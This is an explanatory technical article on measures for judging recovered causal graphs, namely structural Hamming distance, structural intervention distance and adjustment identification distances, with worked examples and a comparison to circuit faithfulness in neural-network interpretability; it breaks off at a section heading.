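# Structural and interventional distance measures for judging recovered causal models

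## Recovered causal models and the measures used to judge them

A causal model describes how the variables in a system influence one another, precisely enough to predict what will happen when someone changes one of them. Geneticists use such models to choose which gene to switch off, and doctors use them to choose between treatments. The model is usually unknown, so researchers have to recover it from data. The field that develops methods for doing this is called causal discovery. Mechanistic interpretability, a younger field, has a similar aim for artificial neural networks. Its researchers look for the parts of a trained network that produce a given behaviour.

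Researchers can judge a recovered model by counting how many of its connections match those in the correct model. They can also use it to predict the result of a change, then make the change and compare the actual result with the prediction. These two methods can rank the same two models differently, and a researcher who then chooses by the wrong method ends up acting on the worse model.

### Graphs, and the difference between seeing and setting

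Researchers usually draw a causal model as a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Each node stands for a variable, each arrow (or edge) for a direct influence, and no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. If an arrow runs from A to B, then A is a parent of B. Any node reachable from A by following arrows is a descendant of A, and A is its ancestor. The recovered graph is a method's estimate of the true graph, which researchers take as correct.

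A DAG shows which variables influence which, and a structural causal model also shows how strongly. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* gives the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition, in which the model has four parts: exogenous variables U, whose values come from outside the model; endogenous variables V, whose values the model determines; an equation for each endogenous variable that computes its value from its parents and an outside disturbance; and a probability distribution over U. We generate one case, such as a patient, by drawing values for U and then solving the equations in order, parents before children.

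An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces one of those equations with a fixed value. *One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) describes how this changes the graph by deleting every edge that enters X. The usual causes of X no longer affect it, but the equations downstream of X stay the same.

Observing that X equals x is different from intervening to set X to x, as hospital records from 1986 illustrate. The records, which Gutmann (2025) uses in teaching slides at the University of Edinburgh, give the success rates of two procedures for removing kidney stones.

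| | Open surgery | Minimally invasive procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better on both small and large stones but worse overall, because more of its patients had large stones, which are harder to treat. Three quarters of the open-surgery patients had large stones, compared with 23% of the others. Stone size S is a confounder because it influences both the treatment T and the recovery R. The graph has the arrows S → T, S → R and T → R.

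Suppose the hospital gave every patient open surgery. The patients treated would then have the whole group's mix of stones, 51% small and 49% large, and the expected success rate would be 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730, or 83.3%. For the minimally invasive procedure, the same sum is 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688, or 77.9%. The observed rates favour the minimally invasive procedure by 4.6 percentage points, but the rates expected if everyone had the same treatment favour open surgery by 5.4. (This takes the table's percentages as exact and assumes that there is no other confounder.) Lu (2023) explains in *Causal Confirmation Measures* that the two calculations differ only in their weights. The observed rate weights each stone size by its share among patients who had that treatment, while the expected rate uses its share among all patients.

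### Adjusting for parents

The calculation follows from the graph. The joint probability of the three variables splits into one factor per variable, each depending only on that variable's parents:

P(s, t, r) = P(s) · P(t | s) · P(r | s, t)

Under do(T = t) the doctors no longer choose the treatment by stone size, so the factor P(t | s) drops out. Summing what remains over the stone sizes gives the probability of recovery. The same reasoning works in any DAG. For a variable X with parents PA, and an outcome Y that is not one of those parents,

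P(y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(y | x, pa) · P(pa),

where the sum runs over all values pa of the parents. If Y is itself a parent of X, then changing X cannot affect it, and the answer is simply P(y). Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, give the rule in this form. An adjustment set is any set of variables that one can put in the place of PA and still get the right answer. The parents always qualify, provided that the graph is right and the data include all of them. Other sets often qualify too, and Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald (2024), in *Adjustment Identification Distance*, point out that adjusting for parents makes statistically inefficient use of the data.

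All of this takes the parents from the graph, so a wrong graph can produce a wrong formula. Lu gives an example where adjusting would be a mistake. A drug helps patients recover by lowering their blood pressure, but it has a side effect. Patients who took the drug do worse within both the high and low blood pressure groups, but better overall. The overall figure is the one to trust because the drug works by moving patients from the high group to the low group. Adjusting for blood pressure would remove this benefit from the estimate and leave only the side effect.

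### What observational data cannot settle

We cannot tell from the kidney-stone table which graph is right. If the arrow S → T is reversed, so that treatment influences stone size, the new graph can generate exactly the same 700 records. Under the original graph, open surgery has a 5.4-point advantage. Under the reversed graph, T has no parents, so no adjustment is needed and the other procedure has a 4.6-point advantage. We reject the reversed graph because we know, from outside the data, that the stones had their size before treatment.

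A causal graph implies a pattern of conditional independences in the data. In a chain X → Y → Z, X and Z are related, but not among cases with the same value of Y. The reversed chain X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z imply the same pattern. Only X → Y ← Z differs, because X and Z are independent overall but become related when Y is held fixed. All the graphs that imply the same conditional independences form a Markov equivalence class. Without further assumptions, observational data can at best identify this class (Brouillard, Squires and colleagues, 2024, *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data*). Many methods therefore return a completed partially directed acyclic graph, or CPDAG, which has an arrow where the edge has the same direction in every graph in the class and a plain line where the direction varies.

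Even recovering the class takes assumptions. One is that no unmeasured variable influences two or more of the measured ones. Another, called faithfulness, is that whenever two variables are independent in the data, possibly after holding others fixed, the graph separates them in the corresponding way. Faithfulness fails if a drug raises blood pressure by one route and lowers it by exactly as much by another. The drug and blood pressure then look unrelated, and a method that relies on independence tests will miss both routes. Finite samples add further errors.

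Brouillard and colleagues note that single-variable interventions on all but one node make the true graph identifiable, and that fewer are generally enough. But experiments on people or climates are often expensive or impossible, so methods still return graphs with mistakes, and evaluating those graphs requires deciding which mistakes matter.

### Counting edges

The usual score is the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of node pairs whose edge is missing, extra or wrongly directed in the recovered graph. A perfect recovery scores zero. Conventions differ on how to count reversed edges. Butler and colleagues warn that a formula based only on insertions and deletions counts a reversed edge twice, once as missing and once as extra.

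Precision, recall and F1 come from the study of classifiers. Let TP be the number of true edges that the method found, FP the number of edges it reported that are not in the true graph, and FN the number of true edges it failed to find. Then

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of reported edges that are right;
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of true edges that the method found;
- F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), their harmonic mean.

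If a method returns only two arrows for the kidney-stone graph, T → S and S → R, it has one arrow right, one reversed and one missing. The SHD is 2, or 3 if reversals count twice. With directions included, as in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026), there is one true positive, one false positive and two false negatives, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.4. Some papers, such as *Causal Discovery as Dialectical Aggregation* (2026), instead compute F1 on the skeleton, the graph with its arrowheads removed. On that count, the method found two of the three connections and reported no false ones, so F1 doubles to 0.8. The skeleton score ignores the reversed arrow, which is the error that would lead the hospital to the wrong procedure.

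When true edges are rare, SHD can rank an empty graph above one that contains every true edge. With three true edges among ten variables, a method that finds all three but adds four spurious ones scores 4, while an empty graph gets a better score of 3. Brouillard and colleagues raise the same problem and suggest precision and recall as a complement.

Still, edge counts are easy to compute and explain, and they don't assume a particular use of the graph. A biologist who wants to know how a cell's components affect one another, for its own sake, has good reason to care about every edge equally. Edge counts become a problem when someone wants to use the graph to decide how to act.

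### Three families of measure

Edge-counting measures, such as SHD, precision and recall, compare only which edges two graphs have. Graph-based interventional measures count the cause-and-outcome pairs for which the recovered graph gives a wrong formula for the effect. They include the structural intervention distance (SID) of Peters and Bühlmann and the wider family of adjustment identification distances (AID) from Henckel and colleagues. Distributional measures compare the outcomes a model predicts under an intervention with the actual outcomes. For example, *PACER* (2026) includes a score based on the likelihood that the learned model assigns to data from interventions absent from its training data.

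Edge counts and graph-based interventional measures require the true graph, which in practice tends to mean using simulated data. Distributional measures don't require the true graph, but they do require interventional data or a simulator. Henckel and colleagues prefer to compare graphs alone, because evaluating a data-driven distance generally requires large samples and is feasible only for small graphs, and because a graph-based result doesn't depend on sample size or the choice of density estimator. Brouillard and colleagues lean towards distributional measures, arguing that predicting the effect of an unseen intervention is closest to what most practitioners care about.

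Brouillard and colleagues reviewed 167 causal discovery papers published between 2019 and 2024 at major machine-learning conferences. Every paper that used simulated data reported a structural measure, and 9.1% reported an interventional one. The review counts SID as structural and uses "interventional" to mean distributional measures. Of the papers whose real-world data contained interventions, 89% scored no predictions about them. The choice of measure matters if different measures rank methods differently, and *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026), which reports both SHD and a version of AID, treats it as a common observation that the choice of metric affects how algorithms compare.

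### The same problem inside a neural network

A neural network passes an input through layers of units. Each unit computes a number, its activation, from the numbers before it, so the network is already a structural causal model. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) writes a small one as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two hidden layers, and Y is the output. Once the input is fixed, nothing is random. Setting a unit in H₂ to zero is an intervention in Pearl's sense, and so is activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another.

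Experiments on a neural network are easy to run. Researchers can set any internal variable to any value, each test takes one more run of the network, and intervening directly removes the need to adjust for confounders. But researchers seldom have a true graph that shows which small part of the network does a particular job. The code gives the complete wiring, which connects nearly everything to nearly everything else. Two partial substitutes are circuits that researchers have worked out by hand, which may be incomplete or wrong, and small models with a known mechanism, such as those in the InterpBench collection.

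A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that someone proposes as the part that carries out a behaviour. For example, the behaviour might be naming Anna when a language model has to continue "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to". *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 963 connections in a published circuit for this task. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a circuit must be able to fully recreate the model's behaviour on its own. Few circuits in large language models would meet that definition.

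To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it by replacing the signals there. Zero ablation replaces each signal with zero, mean ablation with its average over many prompts, and resampling with its value on another prompt, called the donor. The components inside the circuit still compute normally, but some of their inputs are now replacement values.

Circuit faithfulness is how closely the network's output survives this treatment. There are several ways to put a number on it. Geng and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the intact model's predictions and the circuit's; they flip its sign, so that 0 is perfect and lower is worse. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a ratio,

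(m_patched − m_corrupt) / (m_clean − m_corrupt),

in which m is the logit difference, the margin by which the model's raw score for one answer exceeds its score for another. The clean run uses the original text and the corrupt run an altered one. In the patched run the text is the altered one, but the circuit's connections carry their values from the clean run. If the margin is 3.0 on the clean run, −1.0 on the corrupt run and 2.4 on the patched run, circuit faithfulness is 3.4 / 4.0, or 85%, which happens to be the threshold that the animacy researchers set for accepting a circuit. A simpler option is to count how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) scores agreement with the model's own choice even where that choice is wrong, since a circuit that explains the model should reproduce its errors.

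The word "faithfulness" has two meanings here. In causal discovery, it is the assumption that independences in the data reflect the graph, while in interpretability it is a circuit's score in an experiment. A circuit can score 100% whether or not the causal discovery assumption holds.

The same families of measure apply to neural network circuits with little change. Precision and recall against a hand-found circuit are based on edge counts. Circuit faithfulness belongs with the distributional measures, since it compares outputs under intervention. However, an intervention on a network is not always a fair test. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that, across a wide range of methods, the altered activations are often unlike any the network normally produces. The network's response to them may reveal little about how it ordinarily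 works.

### Checking a measure against interventions

One can test a measure on either gene networks or circuits by ranking several candidates by the measure, ranking them again by intervention success, and comparing the two rankings. An intervention succeeds when the measured outcome matches what the recovered model predicted or what the person intervening wanted.

A measure can be tested on pairs of candidates. It misranks a pair when it gives the better score to the candidate that does worse on the outcome the measure is meant to predict. Geng and colleagues state this formally for circuits. Let Q be the share of fresh prompts on which a circuit reproduces the model's answers, and F its circuit faithfulness on a separate set of prompts. F misranks a better circuit B and a worse circuit W when Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

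This invented example has four recovered graphs over five variables. The variables form 20 ordered pairs of cause and outcome, and an experimenter checks the predicted effect for each pair.

| Recovered graph | SHD | Rank by SHD | Effects predicted correctly | Rank by success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 12 of 20 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 17 of 20 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 18 of 20 | 1 |
| D | 7 | 4 | 8 of 20 | 4 |

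Graph A has only two errors, but both are reversed arrows between a cause and a confounder. Graph C contains every true arrow plus four extra ones, which do little harm beyond making the estimates noisier. Of the six pairs, SHD misranks A–B, A–C and B–C and ranks the three pairs with D correctly, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as expected from random guessing.

Rank correlation summarizes the same comparison as a number between −1 (exactly reversed) and 1 (identical). Kendall's version subtracts the number of misranked pairs from the number of correctly ranked ones and divides by the total number of pairs, which gives (3 − 3) / 6 = 0. Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the gap between a candidate's two ranks and n is the number of candidates. The gaps are 2 for A, 2 for C and 0 for the others, so the result is 1 − 48/60 = 0.2. Spearman's result is slightly higher because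 SHD ranked the worst graph last.

Neither number measures how much a user loses from a misranking. Someone who picks the graph with the lowest SHD gets 12 correct effects and forgoes 18. A second measure that ordered the graphs C, B, D, A would misrank one pair in six (A and D) and have a Kendall correlation of 0.67, but a user who wants only the best graph would lose nothing. Geng and colleagues therefore report both the rate of misranking and the average loss of behaviour over the misranked pairs.

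Four candidates can be ranked in only 24 orders, so a measure that ranks at random will produce the correct order about once in 24 tries. Geng and colleagues keep ties in the denominator of the misranking rate, which lowers the reported figure. They also compare only circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit may preserve more behaviour simply because it leaves out less of the network.

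## One wrong edge: structural Hamming distance against structural intervention distance

The structural Hamming distance (SHD) gives every wrong edge the same weight, however much it distorts the predicted effects. *Structural Intervention Distance for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (Peters and Bühlmann, 2015, the published version of their 2013 paper) gives a five-variable example. In the true graph, X1 causes X2, and X1 and X2 both cause Y1, Y2 and Y3. One recovered graph only adds the arrow Y1 → Y2, and another only reverses the arrow between X1 and X2. Both have one wrong edge, so both have an SHD of 1.

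Adjusting for parents gives the correct effect for all 20 ordered pairs with the extra-edge graph, but for only 12 with the reversed-edge graph. The structural intervention distance counts the wrong effects, so it is 0 for the extra-edge graph and 8 for the reversed-edge graph.

### The eight wrong effects

The table illustrates the eight errors with invented numbers. In this example, each variable equals the sum of its parents plus independent noise with a variance of 1. The size of an effect is the average change in the outcome when someone raises the cause by one unit.

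| Effect | True size | Size from the reversed-edge graph | Reason for the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 on X2 | 1 | 0 | X2 is now a parent of X1, so the rule gives no effect |
| X2 on X1 | 0 | 0.5 | X2 now has no parents, so the whole dependence counts as an effect |
| X1 on Y1, on Y2 and on Y3 | 2 each | 1 each | Adjusting for X2 removes the part of the effect that runs through X2 |
| X2 on Y1, on Y2 and on Y3 | 1 each | 1.5 each | Without adjustment for the confounder X1, its influence counts as part of the effect |

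The other 12 effects are those of a Y variable on another variable. Each Y has parents X1 and X2 in both graphs, so the formulas are identical.

In the extra-edge graph, only Y2 has different parents, so only the four effects of Y2 could go wrong. X1, X2 and Y1 are all parents of Y2 in this graph, and the rule correctly gives no effect on any of them. For the effect of Y2 on Y3, the user now adjusts for X1, X2 and Y1 instead of X1 and X2 alone. The formula becomes

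Σ p(y3 | x1, x2, y1, y2) · p(x1, x2, y1) = Σ p(x1, x2, y1, y2, y3) / p(y2 | x1, x2, y1),

where the sums run over x1, x2 and y1. In the true graph, Y1 and Y2 are independent once X1 and X2 are fixed, so the denominator equals p(y2 | x1, x2). Summing over y1 then gives back the correct formula.

The user also gets the correct effect of Y1 on Y2, despite the false arrow between them. After adjusting for X1 and X2, the user finds no remaining dependence and computes an effect of zero. An arrow in a recovered graph only allows for an effect, and the user still estimates the size of that effect from the data.

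Observational data can reveal the extra arrow, the harmless error, because a large enough sample would show an independence that conflicts with it. The reversed edge is the harmful error, but observational data can't reveal it because the graph with that edge implies the same independences as the true graph, which puts the two in the same Markov equivalence class.

### The definition and the graphical test

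Let G be the true graph and H the recovered one. A distribution fits G if it is the product of each variable's probability given its parents in G, as in the kidney-stone example. The effect of variable i on variable j is correct in H if, for every distribution that fits G and every value x, adjusting for i's parents in H gives the same distribution of j under do(i = x) as adjusting for i's parents in G. SID(G, H) is the number of ordered pairs (i, j) for which the effect is incorrect.

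The definition covers every distribution because a single one could be misleading. If all the variables were independent, any recovered graph would give correct effects, even if its arrows were wrong. The count is the same for "soft" interventions, which give a variable a random value instead of a fixed one.

Nobody can check infinitely many distributions one at a time. Peters and Bühlmann therefore prove an equivalent test that needs only the two graphs. It is Proposition 6 in the preprint and Proposition 2 in the published paper. The effect of i on j is wrong in either of these cases:

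- j is a parent of i in H but a descendant of i in G;
- j is not a parent of i in H, and i's parents in H are not a valid adjustment set for this effect in G.

A set Z is a valid adjustment set in G if it satisfies two conditions. First, apart from i itself, Z must contain no variable on a directed path from i to j, which is a path whose arrows all point towards j, and no descendant of such a variable. Second, Z must block every other path between i and j. Z blocks a path if the path passes through a member of Z where two arrowheads do not meet, or if two arrowheads meet at a variable on the path and Z contains neither that variable nor any of its descendants.

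The adjustment set fails this test for all eight errors in the example. The effect of X1 on X2 falls under the first case, because X2 is a parent of X1 in H but a descendant of X1 in G. The effect of X2 on X1 falls under the second, because the path X2 ← X1 has no intermediate variable that could block it. For the effects of X1 on the Ys, the adjustment set is {X2}, and X2 lies on the directed path X1 → X2 → Y. For the effects of X2 on the Ys, the adjustment set is empty, which leaves the path X2 ← X1 → Y open.

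The preprint of Peters and Bühlmann mistakenly omits the exception for i itself, which the published version includes. Without that exception, the condition would rule out adjusting for any descendant of i whenever i affects j, even though adjusting for a descendant A is harmless if i causes both A and j and A has no other connection to j.

### Computing the distance

The algorithm takes the two graphs as tables of zeros and ones and applies the test to every pair.

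1. Work out which variables can reach which others along the arrows of G.
2. For each variable i, look up its parents in H. Then search G for every variable that i can reach by a non-directed path that these parents leave open.
3. For each other variable j, record an error if j is a parent of i in H although i affects j in G.
4. Where that check doesn't settle the matter, record an error if one of i's parents in H lies on a directed path from i to j, or descends from a variable on one. Also record an error if j is among the variables found in step 2.
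5. Add up the errors.

*Structural Intervention Distance* (Peters, 2015) documents an R package that also returns the table of wrong pairs, so a user can see which effects are wrong as well as how many.

With ordinary matrix multiplication, the worst-case time to compute the structural intervention distance grows as p⁴ · log p for p variables. Peters and Bühlmann needed almost 7,000 seconds for a pair of sparse graphs with 1,000 variables. Henckel and colleagues later found a much faster way to compute the same distance, which took 7.3 milliseconds on graphs of that size and sparsity. The original package took one to two hours on the same laptop.

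SID covers interventions on one variable at a time and assumes that the data include every common cause. Allowing interventions on several variables at once would raise the number of effects from p(p − 1) to p(2^(p−1) − 1), or from 20 to 75 in the five-variable example. Some of these effects may also have no valid adjustment set.

### What each kind of error costs

SID is zero exactly when the recovered graph H contains every arrow of the true graph G, pointing the right way. Such a graph always scores zero because it passes the test in both cases. If j is a parent of i in H, then j cannot be a descendant of i in G. If it were, the arrows leading from i to j would also be in H and would form a cycle with j → i. If j is not a parent of i in H, then i's parents in H are a valid adjustment set in H, and they are also valid in G because every path in G exists in H and removing arrows cannot open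 a path that the set blocks.

For the converse, suppose G has an arrow i → j that H lacks. Take a distribution in which j equals i plus noise and every other variable is pure noise. Changing j does nothing to i. But i is not among j's parents in H, so the user does not remove the dependence between them and counts it as an effect of j on i. Each missing or reversed arrow therefore makes at least one effect wrong, and SID is at least the number of such arrows.

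One edge error can make at most 2(p − 1) effects wrong. Reversing an arrow changes the parents of two variables, and each of these has p − 1 effects on the others. With five variables the limit is 8, which the reversed arrow in the example reaches. The same pattern with more Y variables reaches the limit at any size. Adding or deleting an arrow changes the parents of only one variable, so it can make at most p − 1 effects wrong.

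Deleting an arrow from the five-variable graph gives an SID between those of the two errors in the example. Without X1 → X2, the user no longer adjusts for X1 when computing the effects of X2, and all four of them are wrong. Without X1 → Y1, three effects of Y1 are wrong. So single errors with an SHD of 1 have SIDs of 0, 3, 4 and 8. In larger graphs, one deletion can make many effects wrong. Henckel and colleagues deleted one random arrow from each of 300 random graphs with 30 variables, which made an average of 11.2 effects wrong.

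SID depends on which graph is treated as the true one. It is above zero when the true graph has arrows and the recovered graph has none, but zero when the two are swapped. In the five-variable example, adding Y1 → Y2 by mistake leaves SID unchanged, while missing it when it is real raises SID by 1. Published formulas differ in which graph comes first, so the order is worth checking before comparing them. *A Causal Energy Prior for Learning Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) notes that Peters and Bühlmann use the opposite order from its own.

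Peters and Bühlmann suggest averaging the two directions when neither graph is an estimate of the other. But Taeb, Guo and Henckel (2025) show in *Model-oriented graph distances via partially ordered sets* that even a symmetrized version violates the triangle inequality, which requires that a detour through a third graph is never shorter than the direct route. With two variables, for example, the graphs X → Y and Y → X disagree on both effects, so the averaged distance between them is 2. Each is 0.5 from the empty graph, so the detour through it has length 1. This is a drawback for theoretical work that needs a true metric on graphs, but it does not affect the ranking of several candidates against one true graph, because every comparison is with the same graph.

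### Why a fully connected graph can score perfectly

A fully connected recovered graph has an arrow between every pair of its p variables. If the arrows follow the true causal order, the graph contains every true arrow and its SID is 0. When the true graph is empty, SHD reaches its maximum of p(p − 1)/2, while SID is still 0.

This follows from what SID measures. In a full graph with the right order, the user adjusts for every variable that comes before the cause, which always includes its true parents. The extra variables do no harm when data is unlimited. But in a graph of 40 variables, the last one in the order has 39 parents, and regressing on all of them with 100 samples would give very noisy estimates. Peters and Bühlmann treat this as a separate problem of regression and variable selection.

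For users who do want to penalize extra arrows, they suggest reporting a second number, the difference in the number of edges (DNE):

DNE(G, H) = | edges in G − edges in H |

The two graphs are identical exactly when SID and DNE are both zero. An SID of zero means that H contains all of G's arrows, and if H also has the same number of arrows, it has no extra ones. DNE means little on its own, since a missing edge and an extra edge cancel out. Even together, the two numbers don't always rank graphs. The extra-edge graph has an SID of 0 and a DNE of 1, while the reversed-edge graph has an SID of 8 and a DNE of 0, so ranking them requires deciding how many wrong effects count as much as one extra edge.

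Adding arrows at random is a poor way to lower the SID, because the benefit depends on having the variables in the right order. Peters and Bühlmann compared random sparse graphs with random fully connected ones. With 40 variables, the average SID was 134.3 for the sparse graphs and 110.3 for the full ones, so drawing every possible arrow reduced the errors by less than a fifth.

SHD's bias towards sparse graphs runs the other way, which is why *Ordering-based Causal Discovery via Generalized Score Matching* (2026) reports both measures.

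### Does SID count real errors?

SID counts an effect as wrong if the error appears in even one distribution, so it could greatly overstate the errors in distributions that occur in practice. To check, Peters and Bühlmann generated 10,000 pairs of random graphs with 5 variables and another 10,000 with 20. In each pair, they treated one graph as true and built a linear model on it. They drew each arrow's strength at random, with either sign and an absolute value between 0.1 and 1, and gave every variable normally distributed noise with variance 1.

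In a linear model, one number describes the effect of i on j, namely the change in the average of j per unit of i. Adjusting for parents amounts to regressing j on i and i's parents and reading off the coefficient of i. If Σ₂ is the covariance matrix of i and its parents, and Σ₁ is the row of covariances between j and those same variables, then

effect = Σ₁ · Σ₂⁻¹ · (1, 0, …, 0)ᵀ.

X2 has no parents in the reversed-edge graph, so the formula for its effect on Y1 reduces to the covariance of X2 and Y1 divided by the variance of X2. With the invented numbers above, this gives 3/2 = 1.5, as in the table.

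The researchers computed every effect from both graphs and counted the pairs of variables for which the two results differed by more than 10⁻⁸. This count equalled the SID in all 20,000 cases. SHD was much less informative, since among the small graphs, pairs of graphs with an SHD of only 1 or 2 had widely varying SIDs.

So for random linear models, an error that could show up almost always does. But the test left out sampling error, because the covariances were calculated from the model itself. The count also treats a difference of one millionth the same as a difference of 2, so it doesn't measure how wrong an effect is.

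### When a method returns a whole equivalence class

Graphs in the same Markov equivalence class can have very different SIDs. When a method returns a class, Peters and Bühlmann report the lowest and highest SID among its members. To save time, they split the variables into groups connected by undirected edges, find the best and worst orientation of each group separately, and add up the results. For groups of more than eight variables, they use a rougher version that considers every set of undirected neighbours as possible parents.

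A chain shows how far apart the two bounds can be. Suppose the true graph is X1 → X2 → … → Xp and a method recovers the correct class. The class includes the true chain, so the lower bound is 0. It also includes the fully reversed chain, which gets every effect wrong, so the upper bound is p(p − 1), the largest possible SID. In the reversed chain, each variable's parent is the variable that follows it in the true chain. To estimate the effect of an earlier variable on a later one, the user adjusts for a variable on the causal path, or finds that the outcome is a parent and concludes that there is no effect. To estimate the effect of a later variable on an earlier one, the user makes an adjustment that leaves the path between them open, and so finds an effect that doesn't exist.

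The other members of the class are chains that start at some variable Xk and run outward in both directions. For each of the k − 1 variables before Xk, all p − 1 effects are wrong, and for Xk, k − 1 effects are wrong, which makes (k − 1)p in total. With five variables, the members have SIDs of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. A user who picks one at random gets half of the effects wrong on average, even though the method has found everything that can be learned from the independences in the data.

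Other graphs belong to much smaller equivalence classes. The method FLOP recovers a class, so *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* tests it by picking a random member of that class as its answer. On random graphs with 50 variables, the classes were small and FLOP beat DirectLiNGAM, which uses the shape of the noise to find directions. On chains of 50 variables, FLOP recovered all the connections but in effect oriented them at random, and DirectLiNGAM did better.

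The upper bound of the interval is the score of the worst single graph in the class, and the number of effects that at least one member gets wrong can be higher. Peters and Bühlmann state that subtracting the upper bound from p(p − 1) gives the number of effects that every member gets right, but this fails when the true graph is the fork X1 ← X2 → X3. The other two members of its class get three effects wrong each, so the upper bound is 3 and the subtraction gives 3. Those two members get different effects wrong, so none of the six effects is right in every member.

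Researchers have handled the interval in different ways. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) assumes that every undirected edge points the right way, which for a chain gives a perfect score to a method that has found no directions. Henckel and colleagues object that the interval is hard to interpret and can take exponential time to compute exactly. They propose a single number, calculated as if the user draws no conclusion about effects that the class does not determine.

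### The ranking reversal

Peters and Bühlmann also compared four discovery methods on simulated data from sparse linear models. The PC algorithm removes edges by testing for conditional independence, then directs the remaining edges where it can. Conservative PC uses stricter criteria for assigning directions. Greedy equivalence search (GES) adds and removes edges to improve a statistical score. These three methods return equivalence classes. The fourth, greedy search with equal error variances, assumes that every variable's noise has the same variance, which lets it recover a single graph. The simulated data met this assumption. As a baseline, Peters and Bühlmann drew random graphs without using the data.

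The table gives averages over 100 experiments with 40 variables. Lower is better on both measures.

| Method | SHD, 100 samples | SID, 100 samples | SHD, 1,000 samples | SID, 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 22.6 | 91.3 to 124.2 | 15.3 | 62.1 to 91.9 |
| Conservative PC | 27.2 | 56.7 to 147.5 | 17.0 | 13.8 to 89.8 |
| Greedy search, equal variances | 43.7 | 37.2 | 10.6 | 7.8 |
| GES | 45.4 | 58.9 to 65.9 | 17.8 | 19.7 to 43.9 |
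| Random graph | 377.9 | 119.1 | 393.5 | 132.2 |

With 100 samples, PC has the lowest SHD, about half that of greedy search with equal variances. But even the best graph in PC's equivalence class gets 91.3 effects wrong on average, against 37.2 for greedy search. SHD misranks four of the six pairs among the four methods, whether we use the lower or upper bound of SID. Its Kendall correlation with SID is −0.33, so here it does worse than a random ranking would on average.

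Greedy search has an advantage in this comparison because it relies on an assumption that the researchers built into the data. GES does not use that assumption, so its result is stronger evidence against SHD. GES has twice PC's SHD, yet even the worst graph in its class averages fewer wrong effects (65.9) than the best graph in PC's class (91.3). Results varied a lot between individual experiments, but with 100 experiments the standard errors of these two averages are only about 4 and 6.

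Extra edges explain part of the reversal. The true graphs had about 30 edges on average, so no more than about 30 of the errors in greedy search or GES can be missing or wrongly directed edges. At least about 14 must be extra edges, which raise SHD by one each but do little harm to the effects if the order is right. An empty graph would have had an SHD of about 30, lower than that of either method.

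The paper describes PC as the worst method by SID in this setting, in both the preprint and the published version. This is true by the lower bound if we exclude the random baseline. By the upper bound, conservative PC is worse, at 147.5 against PC's 124.2. Conservative PC leaves more edges undirected, so its class contains both better and worse graphs than PC's. With 1,000 samples, PC is the worst of the four on both bounds, though only narrowly on the upper one. Greedy search now ranks first on both measures, so the top ranking is no longer reversed, but PC is still second by SHD.

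With small samples, comparing PC with a random baseline gives very different results under the two measures. With 5 variables and 100 samples, the random graph had a lower SHD than PC in only 8 of 100 experiments, but had a lower SID than the worst graph in PC's class in 77. Peters and Bühlmann conclude that PC finds connections more reliably than directions, and that relying on SHD leads researchers to underestimate how much data they need to predict effects from a recovered graph.

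## Chain and full graph: distances that depend on how the graph is used

The structural intervention distance (SID) assumes that the graph's user adjusts for parents. Someone who uses the same graph differently might make different mistakes. Henckel and colleagues therefore include how the graph is used in the definition, which makes SID one of a family of adjustment identification distances (AID).

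### Strategies and verifiers

An identification strategy represents how a user works with the graph. It takes a graph, a cause T and an outcome Y, and returns a formula for the distribution of Y under do(T = t), or "none" if the graph does not determine the effect. The strategy must be sound, so its formulas are right whenever the graph is right, and complete, so it returns "none" only when no formula exists.

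A verifier checks each answer against the true graph. It accepts a formula only if the formula gives the right result for every distribution that fits the true graph. AID is the number of ordered pairs (T, Y) for which the verifier rejects the answer. An evaluator who cares about only some effects, such as those on one disease, can count only the pairs for those effects.

No known algorithm can verify every possible formula, so Henckel and colleagues use strategies that return either p(y) or an adjustment formula. The answer p(y) means that T has no effect on Y, and it is correct if Y is not a descendant of T in the true graph. An adjustment formula is correct if its variables form a valid adjustment set in that graph. The three distances differ in when the user assumes no effect and in which variables the user adjusts for otherwise.

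| Distance | The user assumes no effect if | Otherwise the user adjusts for |
|---|---|---|
| Parent-AID | Y is a parent of T | the parents of T |
| Ancestor-AID | Y is not a descendant of T | all ancestors of T |
| Oset-AID | Y is not a descendant of T | the optimal set for T and Y |

For DAGs, parent-AID is the same as SID. Ancestor-AID suits a user who trusts the order of the variables in the recovered graph more than its individual arrows. Adjusting for all of T's ancestors is safe when the order is right, because any set that contains T's parents but neither Y nor any descendant of T is a valid adjustment set.

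The optimal set contains the parents of every variable on a directed path from T to Y, counting Y but not T as a path variable. It excludes T, as well as the path variables and their descendants. The remaining variables tend to explain Y, while T's parents mainly explain T. For a large class of estimators, the optimal set gives the most precise estimate of any valid adjustment set in large samples, and T's parents give nearly the least precise.

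### Five variables in the right order

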